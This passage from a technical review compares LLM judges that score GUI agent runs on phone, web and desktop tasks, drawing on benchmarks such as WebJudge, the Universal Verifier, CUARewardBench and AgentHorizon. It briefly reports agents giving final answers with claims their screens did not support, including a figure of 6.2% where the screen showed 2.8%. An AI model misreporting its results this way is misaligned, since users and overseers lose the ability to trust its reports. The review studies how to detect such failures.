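The two last-frame judges differ in more than their prompts. The baseline's screenshot is smaller, and its input may include the written list of actions, which A3's judge never receives. Some of the 7.3 points could come from that list. Randomness settings can't explain the gap with GPT-5-mini, because OpenAI fixes them for that model.

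The last-frame baseline was also more accurate than A3's essential-state judge on three of the four backbones. It led by 5.7 points with GPT-5-mini, 1.8 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.8 with GLM-4.6V, and trailed by 0.8 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only the GPT-5-mini difference is large, but the baseline needed just 900 to 1,700 tokens per run, a small fraction of what the essential-state judge used. A designer who finds that essential states beat the final screen should check whether a better-worded question about the final screen would do as well.

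### Many pictures in one image

Sequence-state evaluation requires a model to find one detail in an image made of many screens. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Needle in a Haystack*, tested a similar ability with ordinary photographs. They reduced each photograph to 256 × 256 pixels and joined 4, 16 or 64 of them into a square grid. The model received the grid and a caption, and had to give the row and column of the photograph the caption described. In half of the samples, no photograph matched and the correct reply was "-1".

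The table gives the share of photographs that each model located correctly and then its rate of false sightings, which is the share of non-matching captions that it reported as matches.

| Input | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 separate photographs | 97% / 11% | 90% / 8% | 67% / 18% |
| 2 × 2 grid | 95% / 8% | 90% / 12% | 52% / 22% |
| 4 × 4 grid | 83% / 38% | 40% / 34% | 12% / 33% |
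| 8 × 8 grid | 19% / 97% | 30% / 66% | 2% / 49% |

The task was much easier with ten separate photographs than with sixteen in one image, although the comparison is not exact because with separate photographs the model only had to name the right image. On the largest grid, GPT-4o reported a match for 99.6% of the captions that had one and 96.9% of those that didn't, so its answers were almost useless for telling the two apart. This is partly because the photographs are shrunk. Under OpenAI's rules for GPT-4o, an 8 × 8 grid is reduced to 768 pixels a side, which leaves each photograph 96 pixels a side.

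These 2024 models are long out of date. Newer ones do better, but many still lose accuracy as grids grow. In *OddGridBench* (2026), a model has to find the one object in a grid that differs slightly from the rest. Accuracy fell from 36% on the smallest grids to 16% on the largest for GPT-5, from 54% to 41% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and only from 70% to 64% for Qwen3-VL-32B.

Some of these failures are mistakes in counting, not in seeing. *Lost in the Grid* (2026) tested models on game-like boards and found that printing coordinates along the edges raised the accuracy of five open models by 6 to 75 points, depending on the model and drawing style. Without the coordinates, three-quarters of one Qwen model's wrong answers named a cell next to the correct one. A judge of phone runs doesn't have to report a row and column, so the location scores overstate the difficulty it would have. It does need to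 know which screen came later, so these results support numbering the screenshots. The false sightings are more relevant, because a model doesn't need to count to answer correctly when a caption has no match.

Position within the image also affects accuracy. In *HRScene*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) placed a single photograph in different cells of an otherwise white grid and asked models a question about it. The models' accuracy varied with the cell. With grids full of photographs, Gemini 1.5 Pro did better in the corners than in the centre. When a phone run's screenshots are merged into one image, the screens in the centre may be the only evidence that the agent set a filter or a date.

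None of this separates the effect of merging from the effect of shrinking. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *MMLongCite*, come closest to doing so. They gave models the same pictures either separately, joined in fours or joined in sixteens, and kept the original resolution. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, one of the backbones in the phone comparison, had these scores for correct answers, with half marks for partly correct ones:

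| Material | Separate | 4 per image | 16 per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document pages | 65.0% | 61.3% | 54.8% |
| Articles turned into images | 42.3% | 40.0% | 36.4% |
| Photographs | 48.0% | 43.9% | 41.9% |
| Video frames | 64.4% | 60.9% | 65.0% |

Joining four pictures into one image lowered scores by 2 to 4 points, and joining sixteen usually lowered them more. The stronger Gemini 3 Pro lost less than 3 points on photographs with four per image but 14 with sixteen. On document pages, which, like phone screens, have a lot of small text, it fell from 85.3% with four per image to 70.3% with sixteen. It lost nothing on the articles. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the losses come from the order in which a model processes an image. It cuts the image into small patches and processes them row by row across the whole width, so two patches that touch in one picture can end up far apart in the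 sequence, separated by patches from the pictures beside it.

Video tests point to a similar range. *Think Before Watching* (2026) reports that accuracy stays fairly stable on moderately sized grids and drops more noticeably at 5 × 5 and 6 × 6. In *Video Understanding* (2026), results improved up to 12 frames per image and then fell sharply. How the frames were arranged made little difference, though the thesis suggests that details are harder to pick out in a long strip than in a rectangle closer to square.

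Merging several images into one doesn't always hurt performance. *RealBench* (2025) found that closed models generally did worse with one combined image than with separate ones, while open models built for several images tended to do better with the combined image. *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (2026) argues that placing frames side by side lets a model compare them directly. But *VOILA* (2025) measured a drop of about 40% on visual analogies when GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL received a collage, and attributed it to limits on image size.

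For A3, these results suggest that merging the three to five screens of a short window should do little harm, but merging a whole run of 16 or more screens is risky even if the provider accepts the image at full size. This fits Chai and colleagues' advice to use sequence-state evaluation only for fewer than six states. There appears to be no direct test that gives one judge the same phone runs and prompt, once with separate screenshots and once with merged images.

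### Faults inserted into correct runs

All the phone experiments score judges against human labels of success or failure, so they can't show whether a judge that rejects a failed run has identified what went wrong.

In the Booking.com flight search, for example, a final-state judge answers "failure" both for the correct run and for the version in which the number of adults goes back to one, because both end on the same advertisement. The second answer counts as correct, although the judge had no evidence of the error.

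Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measures this by pairing every faulty run with the correct run it was made from. Paired discrimination, written Δ, is the difference between two rates:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

Δ is 1 for a judge that flags every faulty run and no originals, and 0 for a judge that flags both equally often, however many faults it appears to catch. In the flight example, the final-state judge scores 1 − 1 = 0, while a sequence-state judge that passes the first version and fails the second scores 1 − 0 = 1.

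The experiment uses a simulated customer-support desk in which the agent works through text commands instead of screens. The agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, check eligibility, refund the exact amount or escalate the case, and then reply. A script produces runs that are correct by construction. A second program changes one step and replays the rest, so every run has an exact label without human annotation. The test set has 100 correct runs and 50 runs with each of six faults.

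Two judges used the same small open model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters. The reply-only judge received the customer's request and the agent's final reply. The step judge received everything the agent did and was told to check each step. "Caught" below means the share of faulty runs that the judge flagged. This is recall for faults, whereas recall elsewhere is for successes.

| Inserted fault | Reply-only: caught | Reply-only: Δ | Step judge: caught | Step judge: Δ |
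|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | 74% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Refunds the wrong amount | 76% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Stops before resolving the case | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |

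The first four faults leave the reply unchanged, so the reply-only judge gets the same input for the faulty run and its original, and no model could tell them apart. The judge flags some kinds of reply more often than others, even when the run is correct. It flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds but none of 50 correct escalations in three other kinds of case. Skipped checks and wrong amounts occur only where the agent pays a refund, so the judge seemed good at catching them.

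When Mohammadi repeated the test on a newer version of the software that runs the model, the reply-only judge's catch rates on these four faults fell by up to 54 points, to between 20% and 26%. Its Δ was still zero, so what it could detect had not changed.

The step judge flagged none of the 100 correct runs. Its advantage could have come from the extra evidence or from the instruction to check each step, so Mohammadi tested all four combinations on the 200 faults that leave the reply unchanged:

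| Input | Asked to judge the reply | Asked to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | 0 | −0.01 |
| Every step | +0.69 | +1.00 |

(The −0.01 comes from a single verdict that changed between identical inputs.) The judge needed to see the steps, and how much it used them depended on the instruction. When it saw every step but was asked only about the reply, it still caught all 100 refunds with a skipped check or a wrong amount, but only 32 of the 50 requests about invented products and 6 of the 50 repeated lookups.

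This matters for essential-state evaluation, where the model receives the relevant screens but is asked a narrow question about them. If an error is not on the list of states, the model may ignore it even if it is plainly visible.

Even when shown every step, the judge did not reliably check the final reply. In one run, the agent told the customer that it had cancelled a subscription, although the record contained no subscription. The step judge reviewed all six steps, found the procedure correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. The test included four invented promises. The judge caught one of them in all 8 cases, but caught the other three in only 1 of 42 cases. A phone judge that must verify an answer, such as the cheapest hotel night, may need a separate instruction to compare that answer with the screens.

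Taking a majority vote over three samples didn't help either. It took three times as long and caught no more faults, mainly because the samples made the same mistakes. All three samples missed 32 of the 42 invented promises that the vote missed. A smaller model with 8 billion parameters caught 99% of all faults, but it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, and its Δ was −0.01.

Some of these faults would not count as failures on a phone benchmark. In 175 of the 300 faulty runs, the customer still got the right refund or escalation, so a judge that scores only the outcome should pass them. But 75 of the faults that leave the reply unchanged produced a wrong refund, and the reply-only judge had a Δ of zero on those as well.

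The step judge also caught inserted faults more often than real ones. When the same 14-billion-parameter model worked as the agent in 60 cases, an automatic checker found faults in 13, all because the agent stopped too early. The step judge flagged 6 of those 13, compared with 44 of 50 inserted early stops. It also flagged 4 of the 47 runs the checker had passed. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13 and 18 of the 47. In this small sample, where the faults do affect the reply, the step judge raised fewer false alarms than the reply-only judge but missed more real failures.

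## Comparisons on web and desktop runs

Judges for web runs usually work from selected frames instead of merging all the frames or moving a window along the run. Tests of these judges also give evidence on whether an elaborate judge is worth building, which the phone results did not settle.

### Which frames a web judge keeps

*WebVoyager* (2024) gives its judge the task, the agent's final answer and the last *k* screenshots, but no list of actions. It varies *k* on 300 web tasks, with GPT-4V as the backbone and runs of at most 15 steps.

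| Screenshots | Agreement with human labels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Last one | 75.3% | 0.51 |
| Last two | 79.7% | 0.59 |
| Last three | 81.3% | 0.62 |
| All | 85.3% | 0.70 |

The human annotators agreed with one another about equally well, with a kappa of 0.7 before they discussed their differences.

Later users of the WebVoyager judge changed both the number of screenshots and the model. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft send the last 30 screenshots when a run is too long to send whole. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) uses the last 15, with GPT-4o in place of the deprecated GPT-4V. Two results reported for "the WebVoyager judge" may therefore come from different models or different numbers of screenshots.

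Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, built WebJudge to keep the important frames without sending them all. It works in three steps:

1. A model lists the task's key points, using only what the instruction states.
2. In a separate call for each screenshot, the model describes the screen and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. Screenshots rated 3 or higher stay.
3. A last call receives the key points, the remaining screenshots and the full list of actions, and decides whether the run succeeded.

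Xue and colleagues tested it on Online-Mind2Web, their set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Six agents attempted every task, and at least two people labelled each run. The table shows agreement with those labels.

| Judge | Main input | GPT-4o | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues' judge | last screenshot, actions | 79.4% | 79.5% |
| WebVoyager | screenshots, agent's answer | 73.9% | 78.7% |
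| WebJudge | selected screenshots, actions | 83.6% | 85.7% |

(The WebVoyager figures leave out one agent, which gives no final answer.)

With GPT-4o, the WebVoyager judge did worse than a judge that saw only the last screenshot, even though it saw more frames. Xue and colleagues attribute this mainly to the agents' final answers, which often contained claims that the judge believed even though the screens didn't support them.

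WebJudge avoids this by leaving out the agent's answer, so it can't check an answer the user asked for unless the action log happens to include it. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) still based its training reward on WebJudge, and also compared LLM judging with checks of the system's final state on 500 tasks and had experts double-check the verdicts.

### The last page and a log

Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges in AgentRewardBench, a benchmark of 1,302 runs from five sets of web tasks. Most of the judges receive the agent's actions and reasoning, but only the final web page, as a screenshot or an accessibility tree (the web's counterpart of the UI tree).

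The most precise judge, GPT-4o with the accessibility tree, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. Another judge works from a model's summary of the changes between successive pages, so it covers the whole run, but its precision was only 52.5%.

The 70% ceiling partly reflects how few of the web runs succeeded. Rosset and colleagues counted only 356 successes among the 1,302 runs (27%). At that rate, the best judge's figures imply that it accepted about 14% of failed runs. On the phone dataset, where 53% of runs succeeded, the same error rates would give a precision of about 87%, well within the range of the A3 judges. Still, if this judge were used to pick training examples from the web runs, 30% of those examples would be failures.

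Lù and colleagues also varied the final page for a judge based on GPT-4o mini:

| Added to the log | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.7% | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| Last screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% | 70.8% |
| Accessibility tree | 61.5% | 86.1% | 71.7% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% | 70.6% |

The judge achieved most of its performance with the log alone. Lù and colleagues suggest that the extra information in the last row distracts the judge, but the differences between the last three rows are small. As with the phone baseline, adding the tree to a screenshot did not clearly help.

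WebJudge later exceeded 70% precision on the same benchmark, reaching 82.0% with o4-mini as its backbone. Much of the improvement came from the choice of backbone. With GPT-4o, WebJudge reached 73.7%, about 4 points above the best earlier judge using that model, and switching to o4-mini added another 8 points. With o4-mini, WebJudge was also much stricter than the experts on the WebArena tasks, passing 33% of the runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet while the experts passed 55%.

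### The Universal Verifier

Microsoft's Universal Verifier, published by Rosset and colleagues in April 2026, selects frames separately for each requirement of the task. A rubric lists these requirements as criteria, each worth a number of points.

1. From the instruction alone, a model writes the rubric.
2. It scores the rubric once from the agent's actions and statements, without screenshots.
3. It rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion, with one call per screenshot.
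4. For each criterion, a program keeps the few most relevant screenshots. In a tie it prefers the later one, and if a criterion has a highly relevant screenshot, it drops weaker ones from earlier in the run.
5. The model extracts the evidence for each criterion from its screenshots.
6. It corrects any assumptions in the rubric that the screens contradict.
7. It scores the whole rubric again, now with the evidence. Where the agent's claims and the screenshots conflict, the screenshots count. A gap between the two scores can expose a claim that the agent made up.
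8. It looks for side effects the user didn't ask for, such as an extra item in the shopping cart.
9. In a separate verdict, it decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.
10. It classifies any failure and locates the step where it happened.

This method took 65 model calls to judge a run with 47 screenshots and three criteria. WebJudge would need 49, and A3's essential-state judge would need 46 if its windows held three frames and moved one frame at a time.

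A rubric criterion resembles an essential state, and in both methods the list is written before anyone looks at the run. Rosset and colleagues found that this order matters, because when a single model call both wrote and scored the rubric, the model tended to write criteria that fitted what the agent had done.

The Universal Verifier is better suited than A3 to comparing screens that are far apart in a run. If an agent views seven hotel prices, evidence of the first and last can reach the same scoring call, whereas A3's short windows separate them. The verifier's second scoring covers all the evidence at once, so unlike A3, it could also detect that an agent set the number of adults to two and later changed it back to one.

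Rosset and colleagues describe two faults in early rubrics that could also affect lists of essential states. The first is the invented, or "phantom", criterion. One task was to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite, a ticket site, and then find songs by the performers on Spotify. The early rubric also awarded points for ticket information, a link to the event and links to Spotify, none of which the user had requested. The agent scored 5 of 9 points and failed. With an improved rubric, the same run scored 5 of 6 and passed, since the threshold is 80%. Essential-state evaluation has no such margin, so a run that misses a single invented state fails.

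The other fault is that one error cascades from one criterion to the next. An agent had to find which member of two boy bands had the longest surname, and then that person's net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. The improved rubric deducts points for the wrong name but gives credit for correctly looking up Timberlake's net worth. The run fails either way. Cascading errors would also lower the ESAR in A3 but leave the verdict unchanged.

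Rubrics can also include conditional criteria. If the user wants organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has none, only the criterion that matches the shop's stock counts. In A3, the list's author would have to cover both possibilities in one state.

### How well the Universal Verifier agrees with people

Rosset and colleagues compared the three web judges on runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft web agent. In their test data, CUAVerifierBench, Microsoft's experts labelled 140 runs, and annotators managed by the company Browserbase labelled 106 runs on Online-Mind2Web tasks. Each cell gives the result for the 140 runs first, then for the 106.

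| Judge and backbone | Kappa | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 / 0.13 | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 / 0.36 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 / 0.26 | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 / 0.31 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 / 0.58 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

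The Universal Verifier had the highest kappa on both sets and rarely accepted a failed run, but it rejected almost a third of the successful ones.

Some of these percentages are based on very few runs. The published error rates imply that the first set has 81 successes and 59 failures, and the second has 17 successes and 89 failures, so the 31% in the last cell represents about five runs. Even a judge that accepted none of the 59 failed runs in the first set could have a true false-positive rate of up to 5%.

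A bigger problem is that neither set is an independent test of the verifier. Rosset and colleagues developed the verifier on the 140 runs. Over three weeks and 32 experiments, the lead researcher revised it and measured its agreement with the same labels. The labellers also followed the principles that the verifier's prompts encode.

The Browserbase annotators judged their runs twice, first without the Universal Verifier's verdict and then with it. The table above uses the second set of labels, and the next table compares the two sets.

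| | Labels before seeing the verdict | Labels after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Failed runs accepted | 5% | 4% |
| Successful runs rejected | 62% | 35% |
| Successes, by the annotators' count (inferred) | 29 | 17 |

(The 0.63 comes from the single set of verdicts that the annotators saw, and the 0.58 is an average over three.)

Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, but this holds only for the labels the annotators gave after seeing a verdict. Before that, the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.57, well above the verifier's 0.39.

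The annotators were not simply deferring to the verifier, though. One described a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent had set the right filters, and the annotator trusted the result until the verifier flagged a cheaper car in the same list. The verifier's rate of agreement with careful people probably lies between the two columns. Rosset and colleagues give no figures for WebVoyager and WebJudge against the earlier labels, so the size of the verifier's lead on those labels is unknown.

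### Strict prompts and unanimous votes on desktop runs

*CUARewardBench* (2025), from the Youtu-Agent team at Tencent, tests judges on 272 desktop runs, each with fewer than 25 steps. The runs come from seven agents and cover tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a system setting. The benchmark excludes tasks that every agent configuration failed or that nearly all completed. People labelled 139 runs as successes and 133 as failures, and this nearly even split makes precision easier to interpret than on AgentRewardBench.

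The team tested seven openly available models with two prompts for judging whole runs. The lenient prompt has the model describe each frame and then judge the run. The strict prompt also has it identify redundant steps and the first error, and suggest a better action, which gives it more grounds to reject a run.

| Backbone | Prompt | Precision | Recall | Failed runs accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
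| GLM-4.5V-106B | lenient | 76.8% | 92.8% | 29% | 82.0% |
| GLM-4.5V-106B | strict | 82.9% | 77.0% | 17% | 80.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | lenient | 70.9% | 80.6% | 35% | 72.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | strict | 80.0% | 69.1% | 18% | 75.4% |

The 82.9% is the highest precision of any single judge. As on phones, strict wording mainly traded one kind of error for the other. It slightly raised the Qwen model's accuracy and slightly lowered the GLM model's.

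Training a model to operate computers did not reliably make it a better judge. GUI-OWL-32B, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-32B trained to operate computers, was about 2 points less accurate than the original with either prompt. A 7-billion-parameter model trained specifically to judge desktop runs recognised only 20% of successful runs. Its training data came from 43 tasks in the Chrome browser.

The team then combined the GLM model's verdicts from both prompts with the Qwen model's verdict from the strict prompt. Under the unanimous rule, a run gets a label only if all three verdicts agree. This raised precision to 89.8%, and 93.3% of the "failure" labels were right. The published rates imply that the rule labelled about 178 of the 272 runs and left the rest undecided. It was right on 92% of the runs it labelled.

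A majority vote among the same three decided every run and was right on 83.1%, hardly better than the GLM model alone. On the 94 runs where the three did not all agree, the majority was right only about two-thirds of the time. Requiring unanimity therefore identifies the hard runs but doesn't make them easier to judge. It is more useful to a team collecting training examples, which can discard doubtful runs, than to a benchmark that has to score every run.

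Wang and colleagues found a similar trade-off on phone runs with six judging methods and GPT-5-mini. Accepting a run on three "success" votes gave a precision of 90.0% and a recall of 93.3%. Requiring five votes raised precision to 95.1% but cut recall to 67.4%.

### Design or backbone

Rosset and colleagues attribute the Universal Verifier's lead to its design, because running the older judges on GPT-5.2 closed only part of the gap. Wang and colleagues conclude from the phone runs that elaborate pipelines do not consistently improve a judge, and that among competitive methods the backbone model matters more than the pipeline.

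Microsoft's own figures support both sides, depending on the measure. Rosset and colleagues also ran the Universal Verifier on other backbones, so it is possible to change one factor at a time on the 140 runs:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Kappa** | | |
| WebVoyager | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Universal Verifier | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| **Failed runs accepted** | | |
| WebVoyager | 45% | 10% |
| Universal Verifier | 36% | 0% |

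(The verifier's GPT-5.2 figures differ slightly from those in the earlier table because they come from a separate test.)

The better design raised kappa by 0.22 to 0.25, and the better backbone raised it by 0.12 to 0.15. The better backbone cut the false-positive rate by about 35 points with either design, while the better design cut it by about 10 points with either backbone. The verifier's most striking result, its near-zero false-positive rate, therefore depends heavily on GPT-5.2. GPT-4o did no better with a rubric written by GPT-5.2 (a kappa of 0.54, with 34% of failed runs accepted), so its weakness was in reading and scoring the evidence.

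A stronger backbone model doesn't always improve a judge. On the same runs, WebJudge's kappa fell from 0.44 to 0.33 with GPT-5.2 because the judge rejected more than half of the successful runs.

WebJudge is also the only judge that both teams tested. With GPT-5-mini, it was right on 87.6% of the phone runs. On Microsoft's 140 web runs, it was right on 72% with o4-mini and 64% with GPT-5.2. The web runs must have been much harder for it to judge, or their labels much harder to match.

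Part of the reason is the definition of success. Microsoft's labellers forgave small deviations, such as rounding $5.95 to $6, but failed a run if the agent's answer contained an invented fact. In one run, the agent reported a 6.2% improvement when the abstract on its screen gave 2.8%. WebJudge doesn't receive the answer, so it can't apply that rule. Its prompt for Online-Mind2Web has other strict rules. For example, a run fails if the agent filters for items under $25 when the user asked for items under $50.

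Such differences can change many labels. A Microsoft expert rechecked 30 runs that AgentRewardBench counts as successes and rejected 8 of them. Rosset and colleagues left the older judges' prompts unchanged, so some of the Universal Verifier's lead may come from knowing the labelling rules rather than from handling screenshots better. (They are also inconsistent about how many screenshots their version of WebJudge could use. One table puts the limit at 5, and the text at about 30 to 50.)

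The phone study has the larger sample, with 931 runs compared with 246. By a rough calculation, the margin of sampling error is about ±0.12 for the Universal Verifier's kappa of 0.64 and ±0.2 for its kappa of 0.58. Wang and colleagues also had annotators label the runs without seeing a judge's verdict. But they didn't test any of the more recent designs that gather evidence for each requirement, so their conclusion applies only to the pipelines they tried.

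The two studies' results are closer than they first appear when expressed in the same unit. On the 140 runs, the Universal Verifier was 11 points more accurate than the WebVoyager judge with the same backbone. On phones, the simple baseline led the A3 methods by 13 to 14 points with GPT-5-mini. Neither of Microsoft's comparison judges combines the whole run, the list of actions and balanced instructions as that baseline does, so the Universal Verifier has not yet been compared with a good simple judge.

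Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) come closer to that comparison in *VeriCUA*. Their judge looks over the recording, lists the requirements, and chooses which frames to open, enlarge or search until it has settled each requirement. They compared it with three other designs, using Gemini 3 Flash as the backbone for all four. The table shows the accuracy of each design. OSReward is a set of human-labelled runs from four platforms, and the last three columns are web, phone and desktop runs.

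| Judge | OSReward, hard runs | OSReward, all | WebArena | AndroidWorld | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 57.4% | 82.2% | 79.6% | 88.3% | 80.3% |
| Checklist | 63.4% | 83.7% | 81.3% | 91.2% | 83.4% |
| Milestones | 65.7% | 80.2% | 75.4% | 89.4% | 82.1% |
| VeriCUA | 70.4% | 87.2% | 82.7% | 94.3% | 86.3% |

The checklist judge gained only 2 to 3 points over a single call on most sets. The milestone judge, the closest of the three to essential-state evaluation, did worse than a single call on two of the five sets. On the hard runs, the ranking also depends on the measure used. The single call had higher balanced accuracy (64.8%) than the milestone judge (63.2%) or the checklist judge (62.5%).

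The milestone judge had looked much stronger in its designers' own test, where *OS-Themis* (2026) reports that its accuracy was an average of 18.8 points higher than an earlier judge's. That test used different runs and compared it with different judges, but WebJudge also led in its designers' test and then trailed the baseline on phones. VeriCUA's lead also comes from its designers' test, so it may shrink when others test it.

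Even so, VeriCUA beat a single call by 13 points on hard runs, and extra computation didn't close the gap. Sun and colleagues gave the judges similar budgets, so the single-call judge could run ten times on each case. It scored 58.5% on the hard runs, compared with 68.7% for a restricted version of VeriCUA. On the full OSReward set, the gap was only 3 points (83.5% to 86.4%).

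## Judging runs of a hundred steps or more

The phone runs in MobileJudgeBench are mostly short, but web and desktop agents now often work for a hundred steps or more. Current models accept hundreds of images in one request, so a judge could in principle receive every screenshot from these longer runs at full size.

Whether it is practical to give a model every screenshot from a run depends on its context window, the amount of text and images it can take in at once. Under Anthropic's counting rule for recent Claude models, a 1920 × 1080 desktop screenshot takes 2,691 tokens. At one screenshot per step, a run of 121 steps takes about 326,000 tokens, which fits in a window of a million, and a run of 358 steps takes about 963,000, which barely fits. Reducing each screenshot to 512 × 332 pixels cuts these totals to about 28,000 and 82,000 tokens.

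Many judges work within much smaller limits. The tests in *StainFlow* (2026) allow every judge 81,920 tokens, which by the same rule fits about 30 full-size desktop screenshots, and cut the beginning off longer runs. Even when a run fits, the judge may overlook evidence in it. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) tested judges on written records of agents using software tools. Accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. Some of those judges were small models that had to compare two runs at once, so the exact threshold may not apply to a strong model judging one run.

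### Paired recordings of desktop work

*AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of judges on long runs. Its runs have a median of 121 steps and a maximum of 358, and most involve two desktop applications.

Human annotators, not agents, made the recordings. They wrote pairs of instructions that differ in an important requirement, then recorded themselves carrying out each one. A recording should count as a success for its own instruction and a failure for the other, so the 425 pairs gave 850 possible successes and 850 possible failures. Reviewers kept all the failures but only 523 of the successes, because they could not resolve doubts about the other 327.

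Swapping the instructions produces failed runs that look competent from start to finish. It also stops a judge from using length as a clue, because most recordings in AgentHorizon appear as both successes and failures. In the runs that *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collected from real agents, failures are markedly longer than successes. When Qwen 3.6 27B judged the AgentHorizon runs without their instructions, it called about 99% of them successful.

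The drawback is that skilled people rarely get stuck in loops or drift off task. AgentHorizon therefore tests whether a judge can detect a near miss, and its scores may not predict how well the judge detects ordinary agent failures.

One 195-step near miss does what the user asked but also publishes changelog content (a record of changes) that the user had not requested. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the run. A list of essential states cannot catch this error, because such lists leave out what the agent must not do. A judge with the whole run has the evidence, but it has to check for actions that the instruction did not ask for.

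In a 115-step example, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangular accent, but early in the run the person draws a pentagon in Inkscape, a drawing program. The recolouring and export then go as requested, so the run ends with a finished logo whose accent is the wrong shape. A list of essential states would help if it included "the accent is a triangle", because the judge would then have to check the shape as well as the export.

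In a side test on 524 AgentHorizon items, a judge given only the instruction and the final screenshot accepted 41% of successful runs and 43% of failed ones, so its verdicts were useless for telling them apart. Given the instruction and the action log without screenshots, it accepted 82% of successful runs and 66% of failed ones.

### The whole run in one request, or tools to look things up

Lù and colleagues compared two kinds of judge. A direct judge receives every step in one request, with the screenshots each reduced to 512 × 332 pixels and, for some models, merged in groups of four. An agentic judge starts with only the task's identifier and has to open the action log and any screenshots it chooses to view. It works inside a harness, a program that gives the model tools and manages its context.

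The scores below are balanced accuracy, so guessing earns 50%. Lù and colleagues divided the runs into a hard and a simple set by having three open models each judge every run eight times with tools. A run counts as hard if at most 18 of the 24 verdicts were right.

| Model | Hard: direct | Hard: tools | Simple: direct | Simple: tools | Images opened | Cost per run with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
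| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 80.9% | 84.4% | 92.6% | 11.9 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4%* | 77.7% | 88.4%* | 86.3% | 30.2 | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 76.0% | – | 94.6% | 7.8 | $0.66 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6%* | 70.4% | 96.0%* | 93.6% | 6.0 | own hardware |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5% | 69.2% | 94.0% | 91.2% | 8.4 | $0.11 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 69.5%* | 64.6% | 92.7%* | 90.5% | 5.6 | own hardware |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 53.6% | 52.1% | 75.3% | 75.2% | 3.6 | $0.09 |
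| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1% | 46.8% | 86.6% | 87.5% | 1.0 | own hardware |
| Gemma 4 26B | 46.5% | 49.4% | 72.6% | 69.9% | 1.2 | own hardware |

(* Screenshots merged in fours.)

Tools raised GPT-5.5's score on the hard set by 12 points and lowered Gemma 4 31B's by 13. Across the eight models tested with and without tools, they lowered scores by about 1 point on average. Gemma 4 31B probably did worse because it opened so few screenshots. The prompt asks the judge to open at least one, and Gemma opened an average of exactly one. GPT-5.5 opened about 12, roughly a tenth of a typical run. Opening more did not guarantee a better verdict, since Gemini 3.1 Pro opened 30 and was slightly less accurate.

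Scores also depend on the harness. With tools, Qwen 3.6 27B scored 70.4% in one and 51.2% in another. The hard set may also be unfair to agentic judges, because Lù and colleagues selected it from the mistakes of models using tools. But the simple set has the opposite bias, and the direct version of Qwen 3.6 27B still led there.

By a rough calculation, the best scores each have a margin of error of about 3 points, so GPT-5.5 with tools (80.9%) and the direct Qwen judge (77.6%) may be equally accurate. But GPT-5.5 accepted 10% of failed runs and rejected 28% of successful ones, while Qwen accepted 38% and rejected 6%. GPT-5.5 would be much safer for choosing training examples because it accepted fewer failed runs.

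The four best direct judges on the hard set all received merged screenshots, which shows that a good model can judge long runs from images that each contain four small screens. It doesn't show that merging helps, because no model was tested with both merged and separate screenshots. Merging four screens compresses them far less than A3's sequence-state method, which would put a hundred screens into one image.

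Length explains little of the difference between the two sets, since the hard runs have a median of 122 steps and the simple ones 118. Above about a hundred steps, the difficulty of judging a run seems to depend on how small the decisive detail is.

Fetching even a few frames can be expensive. GPT-5.5 used an average of 514,000 input tokens per run, probably because each call resends much of the earlier conversation. At 40 cents per run, 100,000 verdicts for training would cost about $40,000. Lù and colleagues give no costs for direct judges, but the shrunken screenshots of a typical run would take only about 28,000 tokens by the Claude rule.

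### Rereading the run for every criterion

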